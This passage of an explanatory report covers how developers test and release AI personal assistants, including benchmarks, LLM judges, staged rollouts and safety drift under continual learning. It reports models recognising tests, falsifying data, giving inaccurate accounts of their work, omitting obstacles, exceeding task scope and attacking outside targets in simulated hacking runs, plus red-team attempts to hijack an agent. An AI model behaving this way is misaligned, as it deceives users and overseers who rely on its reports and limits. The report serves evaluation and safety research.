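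Prepared prompts reflect what testers imagine people ask, so OpenAI increasingly bases its tests on what people have actually asked. Its *production benchmarks* consist of difficult conversations modelled on real ones in which earlier models gave poor answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports self-harm scores on these benchmarks of 0.917 for GPT-5.5 and 0.945 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 would mean that no reply broke the rules. These scores are useful for comparing versions, but they don't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

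OpenAI builds its factual tests similarly, from conversations in which users flagged an error. It then checks whether a new model repeats that error or makes another one. This is a good use of negative feedback, but it covers only mistakes that somebody noticed.

OpenAI uses *deployment simulation* to estimate how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the replacements automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. In simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of replies that broke the mental health rules fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent, while the share that broke the sexual content rules rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent.

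OpenAI also checked the method's accuracy, which most developers of such tests don't do. It ran GPT-5.5 on conversations that GPT-5.5 had originally taken part in and compared the simulated rates of problems with the real ones. They typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The changes between models call for more caution because OpenAI used a lenient statistical test, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category and no correction for testing several. If nothing had changed in ten categories, one would still be expected to show a "significant" difference.

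A more basic limit for personal assistants is that the user never responds to the new model, because the method replaces only the final reply. An assistant that gradually makes a lonely person more dependent would look harmless in any single reply, and the earlier turns would still come from the old version. A developer could combine the two approaches by starting with a real conversation and having a simulated user continue it. Anthropic did part of this when it had its models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Privacy also limits the sample, since OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It also left out conversations with images or audio.

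### When the test is wrong

Language models judge most of these tests, and their errors matter most when failures are rare. Take 10,000 random conversations with 20 real failures, the 0.2 percent from the earlier example. A judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of good conversations will flag 18 real failures and about 100 good conversations. The flagged rate is then nearly 1.2 percent, about six times the true one. In principle, the developer can correct it:

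true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

This gives 0.2 percent again. But if the developer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.8 percent instead of the true 1 percent, the formula would give 0.42 percent. For rare failures, there is no substitute for having people read what the judge flagged. OpenAI did this in two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour under long time limits. The judge had flagged one violation in each test, and both flags were mistakes. Judges' flags are much more reliable for conversations from the vulnerable group, where 300 conversations would produce about 27 correct flags and 3 false ones.

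Judges can also consistently reward the wrong thing. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against a list of criteria, longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters an answer runs beyond 2,000 on the professional version, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A developer would need a similar correction for warmth if its judges tended to mistake a kind tone for good advice.

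A different problem with simulated users is that they are usually more articulate and patient than real ones. In a published test of a related kind of simulation, OpenAI replayed tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, with a model imitating the tools' responses. Another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation. A developer could test its simulated tenants in the same way, by mixing their messages with those of real tenants.

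Small details in a test scenario can also change the result substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated auditing tool called Inspect Petri to give GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges, with other models imitating every tool. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded internet access more explicitly. People wouldn't give a personal assistant these tasks, but they also don't write careful rules for it, so a test with carefully worded permission will make an assistant look safer than it is.

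The hardest problem is that models often recognise a test. In the Codex replay, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI counted 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 by Sol. When it excluded every case in which either model had shown awareness of the test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

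Apollo Research, an outside firm that looks for deception in models, was more doubtful about its own results. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, 41 to 51 percent of Astra's samples contained a statement that it was being evaluated, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. That seems right, and it is also a reason to prefer tests built from real conversations, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

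### What people find by hand

Human testers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. As part of this work, experienced OpenAI staff who know the Model Spec talk to a new model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Before launching dots, OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to hijack them. The testers posed as colleagues, online marketplaces or other automated agents, and tried to extract private information or add strangers to meetings. Most attempts failed, but the testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and repeated some of the scenarios, which dots then handled correctly.

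Repeating the same scenarios shows only that the repair works on them, so new scenarios are needed to find out whether it works elsewhere. When OpenAI tests a model on adversarial prompts, it takes half of them from an attacking model that it never used to generate training data. The same precaution would suit tests for sycophancy. For example, a team that has trained a model on paired prompts about tenancy deadlines should test it on prompts about medical bills.

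Testers' impressions need a formal role in the release decision, or developers will again override them in favor of quantitative results. A developer could let any two experienced testers hold up a release until someone has investigated their concern. This would cause some needless delays, but for a product with a billion users, a few days' delay seems minor compared with another release like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

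### Which results have stopped a launch?

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch. Its decisions in 2026 give some idea of how it applies that promise.

| Model | What had got worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Score on gory content fell from 0.800 to 0.708; went beyond the user's intent more often in coding tasks | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Written reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often | Released in stages |
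| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Accuracy about its own work; staying within its permissions | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Left out known obstacles more often; more signs of recognising tests; weaker resistance to adversarial prompts | Released, with stricter refusals |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to exceed the scope of its task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse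 on two safety evaluations, without naming them.

Both faults matter for personal assistants, since users can't supervise an errand that the assistant describes inaccurately. The decision is the clearest public case of concerns about an assistant's honesty towards its users stopping a major release. It also shows why a developer needs pass marks for both persistence and restraint. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Training against laziness can teach a model to push through obstacles it should respect, and such a model will look like an improvement if the developer tests only for persistence.

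OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later on 17 November, includes a test called Blocker Deception. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the results, in which the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds like a milder form of the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1. It may have been much milder, or OpenAI may have judged that other improvements made up for it. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how much of this fault OpenAI would accept in a release. thezvi also argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean the developer is losing ground. This may be too pessimistic as a claim about every test, but it fits the increase in signs that models recognize when they are being tested.

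OpenAI's system cards are unusually detailed, but they still leave this gap. The GPT-6 Astra card compares the model's deception and mental-health results with those of its predecessor, but it doesn't give a score on any of these tests that would have stopped the release. Improving on the predecessor is a reasonable minimum, but it is a weak standard if the predecessor had a 77.8 percent failure rate. The card's chapters on OpenAI's safety, health, factual and alignment tests also have no section on sycophancy, although the company reported sycophancy results for GPT-5 and had promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. It may well have run such tests without publishing them. Anthropic has published sycophancy rates for real conversations by subject, which is more informative for a personal assistant, but it did so in a research report that didn't set conditions for release.

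Developers could fairly easily publish each test's pass mark along with the result. They have reasons not to, including the risk that a rival or a journalist will treat a near miss as a scandal. But a test that can block a launch is much more convincing if people outside the company can see what result would have counted as a failure.

### Widening access in stages

Even good tests will miss some problems, so developers should expand access in stages, slowly enough to find those problems before many more people are exposed. The first stage can be inside the company. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it, then restricted its use for an initial period.

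OpenAI's recent release stages outside the company have been short and had a different purpose. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the model went first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The card for the full release followed 13 days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first, with ChatGPT subscribers due to get it within days. Such stages make sense for a model that can find security flaws, but they would reveal little about dependence, because security teams aren't representative of lonely people and dependence takes longer than a week to develop.

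A personal assistant would need to be tested with ordinary users before release. OpenAI's proposed "alpha" phase would recruit volunteers who want to give feedback, and they could report faults nobody had anticipated. But people who volunteer to test software are probably more confident and more critical than average, so a small random sample of adult users would be more representative. If the sample had 10,000 people, 200 of them vulnerable, and each person had five conversations in a week, the rates from the earlier example would produce about 100 failures. That is enough to detect the problem if somebody is looking for it, and few enough to limit the harm.

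Before each stage, the developer should write down the condition under which they would return to the previous version. It could be a single confirmed case of the assistant encouraging suicide, or false reports of success rising by more than a set amount. Thumbs-ups can't be the condition, for the same reasons they can't decide the A/B test.

### What the law requires

Existing laws require less than this procedure does. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans don't prescribe a test, but test results could help a company defend itself if it were accused of breaking them. A separate part of the Act requires providers of the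 most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. New York requires a similar protocol. Both laws concern chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship, so they might cover a general assistant with a memory. Neither law sets a score that an assistant must reach before release or requires the kind of audit for excessive affirmation that Cheng and colleagues have called for.

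## How do you test an assistant that keeps learning?

A release test covers one version of an assistant. If the assistant keeps learning, people soon use a version that nobody has tested, and if it learns from each person separately, there may be as many versions as users. The tenant's assistant could pass every test in January and behave differently by March, because the developer has updated the model that all users share or because the tenant's own copy has changed.

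How much the developer can still check depends on what changes.

| What changes | What the developer can test centrally | What the developer can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, every few hours or days | Every version, before users get it | Harm that takes longer to appear than a version lasts |
| Weights trained for one person | The starting model, the learning rule and a sample of versions from people who agree | Most of the versions in use |
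| Notes, with fixed weights | The model and memory software, using invented histories | How the assistant behaves with most real people's notes |

### Losses too small to notice

Suppose a developer updates a shared model every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding agent, and each update lowers a safety score by 0.1 points out of 100. The developer's test detects only drops of at least 1 point. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, the test never detects the decline, even though the score falls by about 14.4 points over a month of about 144 updates. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the last version to pass the full release tests, would detect the decline at the tenth update, after about two days.

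An alternative is to make the test more sensitive by using more prompts. But random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a drop one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many.

The example assumes that every update moves the score in the same direction. If the changes were random, they would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net change of 1.2 points (0.1 × √144). But training on approval can move the score consistently in one direction, because every update may reward the same slightly over-agreeable replies.

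Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses the fixed reference in a rule for accepting updates. An update must improve at least one chosen objective over the current version and stay within a set distance of the reference on every protected ability. For a personal assistant, these abilities might include refusals and honest reports of failed tasks. The reference eventually becomes outdated, so the developer has to compare any replacement with it in a "bridge" test. If each new reference may be 1 point worse than the last, five replacements could lower a score by 5 points, plus whatever the current version is allowed to lose. Lonkar supports the rule with proofs and a statistical simulation, but hasn't tried it on a real agent.

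Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 144 harmless updates a month would trigger about seven false alarms. Lonkar divides one error budget among all the tests, so each test is stricter and needs more data.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the labeling needed by running the old and new models on the same inputs and asking people to label only the cases where the two models disagree. In the audits that needed labels, this took a median of 327 labels instead of 2,906. More than half of the harmless updates needed none, because the models disagreed so rarely. However, an update can correctly pass and still make the model worse by less than the tolerance, so a fixed reference is still needed. The guarantees also don't cover chat quality or preference scores, and two versions of a personal assistant would word almost every reply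 differently.

A coarser comparison suits assistants better. *RADE* (2026) proposes recording whether each version of the assistant answers a request, declines it, passes it to a person or authorises an action, then counting the requests whose outcome changed. If 40 of 10,000 test requests have gone from a refusal to an answer, someone can read all 40. The count misses answers that have become false, so the developer also needs to score the content of the answers. *RADE* recommends testing each update on new kinds of requests as well as a permanent set.

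### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Real losses can be much larger than 0.1 points. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. Harmful requests to Qwen2.5 then succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, averaged over the four stages, compared with 2.1 percent for the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced that average only to 33.5 percent. For a Llama model, the penalty made almost no difference (43.6 percent with it, 44.2 percent without).

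Leaving out the examples that would have changed the weights most helped more. This lowered the rates to 10.2 percent for Qwen2.5 and 18.3 percent for Llama, but took 51 percent more computation. The researchers used prepared datasets and four large updates, so the figures don't predict the effect of many small updates based on user ratings. They do show that limiting the average change does little to protect refusals.

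The kind of training data also affects refusal rates. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that they fell by 26 to 44 points after training on broad instructions, but by no more than 5.6 points after training on mathematics. It recommends measuring every version a developer deploys instead of guessing from the subject of the training data.

Safety can also improve or worsen between major releases. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks became more successful against newer GPT and Claude models but less successful against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found clear declines in safety between releases in the GPT and Grok families.

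### Fixed weights and growing notes

A developer can avoid drift in the weights by keeping them fixed and having the assistant learn through its notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this in *Learning on the Job* (2026) on 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for next time. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without memory, 10.3 percent when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 percent when it also received the correct solution after a failure. With these corrections, it completed 22 of the 84 requests it had never completed without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

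The gains are substantial, but the feedback was always correct, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The learning was also unreliable, since after solving a task, Mistral Large with corrections solved it again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time. Tablan and colleagues measured task success, which doesn't show whether the growing notes affected refusals.

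*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests a learning assistant by saving read-only copies of its memory after increasing amounts of ordinary use, then giving it the same test requests with each copy. Since the requests don't change and the test adds nothing to the memory, any consistent difference in the responses comes from the accumulated notes. In one example, weeks of routine work lead a developer's assistant to treat access to passwords and similar credentials as normal, and it then fails to mask them.

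The developer of a personal assistant could invent a year of conversations and test the memory after one week, three months and twelve months. At each point, it could repeat the release test's comparison of the assistant with and without its notes, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends. It needs to test usefulness separately from resistance to harmful memories, because *PersistBench* (2026) found that models that use helpful memories well don't reliably resist harmful ones.

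The memory software may change as well. *Reglos* (2026) keeps its model fixed but lets an automated process rewrite the program that manages memory. It accepts a change only if the change improves results on one set of questions and holds up on two other benchmarks. A developer could add safety tests to these acceptance criteria.

### When the changes stay on users' devices

An assistant is hardest to test when each user has separately trained weights. With a million users and a 300-prompt safety test, the developer would have to judge 300 million replies after every round of updates. If the training happens on users' devices, the developer may not have the weights.

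In *federated learning*, each device trains on its owner's data and sends only the resulting changes in weights to a server. The server averages them into a shared model and sends it back for the next round. Encryption can hide each device's contribution, so the server gets only the total.

This protects privacy but hides failures. Suppose a safety score falls by 30 points on 20 phones out of 1,000. The average falls by only 0.6 points, too little for the test in the earlier example to detect. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) describes six kinds of hidden failure, including a gradual loss of safety that compounds because each round starts from the previous average. The paper reviews twelve benchmarks. Four of the six designed for centrally held models measure this loss directly, but none of the six federated ones does, and only one covers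 it partially. The paper contains no new experiment and its ratings involve judgement, but it identifies a serious gap.

Each phone could run invented test prompts with its owner's notes and weights, then report only whether the assistant passed. To protect individuals further, the software could reverse a random quarter of the reports. If a fraction f of phones really fail, the expected share reporting failure is

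0.25 + 0.5f.

If 27 percent of phones report a failure, the developer can estimate that about 4 percent actually had one, without knowing whether any particular report is true. With 100,000 phones, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. With 1,000 phones, the margin is more than 5 points, so the method could easily miss a problem confined to a small group of vulnerable users.

Researchers may be able to test an assistant that monitors its users without seeing much of what it records. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long trial of Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when to offer help. Ten people used it while a model on each person's own computer analysed screenshots. The researchers collected only three kinds of event: a user approving a suggestion, rejecting or dismissing one, or asking for help when Coco had offered none. From these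 they calculated an F1 score, which is high only if most offers are welcome and few chances to help are missed. The score rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

The events showed whether people welcomed Coco's suggestions, but not what else it had learned about them. To study that, the researchers examined one author's week of use. The trial had no control group. Coco adapted by rewriting its instructions, while its weights stayed the same. In a simulated benchmark, Shao and colleagues also trained extra weights. This made the assistant more helpful, raising the same model's F1 score from 0.186 to 0.455, but also much more intrusive, with false alarms rising from 4.7 to 23.4 percent.

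### Testing the learning rule

A developer who can't test every future version can instead test the process that produces them. The developer runs the update rule on several months of simulated conversations and feedback, saves the assistant at intervals, and runs the release tests on each saved version. The simulation should include users whose feedback could teach the assistant bad behavior.

| Simulated user | Feedback | What to check afterwards |
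|---|---|---|
| Typical | Rewards useful replies and often gives no rating | Replies suit her better, and refusals haven't weakened |
| Dependent | Rewards comfort and long conversations | The assistant still encourages outside help and lets conversations end |
| Mistaken | Rejects correct answers that contradict her beliefs | The assistant still gives correct answers, to her and to others |
| Malicious | Rewards a false claim from many accounts | Other users don't receive the claim |

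If the assistant keeps separate weights or notes for each user, each simulated user can train a separate assistant. A shared model should be trained by a mixture of simulated users, and the developer should vary the proportions, because a rule that is safe with 1 percent malicious users may fail with 3 percent. The final tests should use prompts and judges that were not used in the simulated learning. The developer should also repeat each run, because a rule that works well on average may occasionally produce a very bad assistant.

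Simulating three months at one update every five hours would take 432 updates per run. A developer would probably use a smaller model or fewer, larger updates to save money, and either could change the result. Simulating the growth of notes is much cheaper because it requires no training.

The evidence suggests that simulated users predict real behaviour poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators made agents look more successful than they were with people. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulations estimate agents' performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

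These errors matter more when the simulated feedback also trains the assistant. A simulator that approves of everything gives the assistant little to learn from, so the assistant may change less in simulation than it would with real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's work with people.

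None of this shows whether three simulated months predict three real ones. A developer with old records could test this by starting from last year's model, simulating the following months and comparing the predicted changes with those that occurred. A simulation can expose a dangerous learning rule, but until someone makes this comparison, a good result is only weak evidence that the rule is safe.

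### Limits on change and reasons to stop

These tests will miss some problems, so the developer also needs limits while the assistant is learning. One option is to declare beforehand what an update may change, then check everything else for unintended changes. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) develops this approach as "declared change envelopes". For example, an update meant to shorten replies shouldn't change which requests the assistant refuses. The developer should also limit the assistant's total distance from the fixed reference.

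Another safeguard is a *held-out reward signal*, a measure of quality that is never used in training. The specialist ratings and booking records that can check an A/B test could also provide this measure. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the assistant is probably exploiting the reward. But if developers use the held-out measure to decide which updates to keep, it gradually becomes part of the training process. Lonkar therefore requires developers to test each update on fresh data and recheck the automatic judge against a more trusted one, because an update may change the assistant's style in ways that distort the judge's scores. A developer could also reserve some tests for a monthly check and keep those results away from the people and programs that design updates.

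As in a staged release, the developer should set the stop conditions in advance. One should be a confirmed case of serious harm. Others might be a protected score 1 point below the reference or a held-out measure that falls over ten updates. If any condition is met, the developer should stop training as well as new releases. Otherwise the next version could learn from conversations with the faulty one.

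Lonkar also recommends a canary release, which gives each update to a small group first. This works well for faults that appear within hours. But by the time the tenant learns, a month later, that her assistant gave her the wrong deadline, it may have been updated about 144 times.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a shared model is fairly simple. The developer restores an earlier version for everyone and loses any improvements made since. The developer must also remove people's ratings of the faulty version from the training data, or the next update may bring the fault back.

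The notes an assistant keeps for a user have to be corrected separately from its model. Suppose a faulty update makes an assistant too agreeable for a week, and in that week it writes a note that the accountant's manager is plotting against her. The note will still be there after the old model is restored. It could presumably mislead that model, since Tablan and colleagues found that one model can benefit from notes that another wrote. Deleting the note may not be enough. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that a note's influence can survive in summaries derived from it, so the software has to record which notes each summary came from.

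Restoring the whole memory to its state a week earlier would remove the suspicion, but it would also remove her new address and her request to stop suggesting restaurants. A better rollback would quarantine the conclusions the assistant drew during the faulty week, keep the facts she stated herself, and show her the doubtful cases. Shao and colleagues recommend that users be able to inspect, edit, correct or reset what an assistant has learned.

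Individual weights don't allow this sorting. The developer can restore a saved copy from before the fault and perhaps retrain it on feedback that still seems sound, if the user's device has kept that feedback. Trying to remove one lesson from the current weights is riskier. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that this may remove the visible behaviour but leave an influence that reappears when someone words the request differently. Personal weights trained on top of the faulty shared model may also behave unpredictably with the restored one, so the developer should test or reset them too.

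Lonkar notes that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't reverse external actions the assistant has already taken. If the assistant sent the accountant's resignation letter, she needs to know which version sent it and why, and she may need a person's help to put things right.

### What caution costs

Slower updates leave known faults in place for longer. If an assistant gives 1,000 people a day the wrong deadline, two weeks of staged testing for the correction means another 14,000 wrong answers. To limit this harm, developers can switch off a faulty feature, restore an earlier version or add a narrow instruction within hours, and keep the full tests for new behaviour learned from feedback.

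Restricting personalisation can also make an assistant less useful. Coco was of little use to most participants on the first day, and a developer who stopped it from learning then would have lost most of its value. A mistake about when to offer help usually produces only an unwanted suggestion, which the user can dismiss. Developers can therefore reasonably let an assistant adapt this timing to each user, but not how it handles refusals, payments or crisis advice.

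How often an assistant is updated should depend on how quickly people discover its mistakes. A five-hour cycle is therefore defensible for a coding agent. For an assistant that gives advice about tenancies, health and relationships, it seems better by default to update the shared weights monthly and use editable notes in between.
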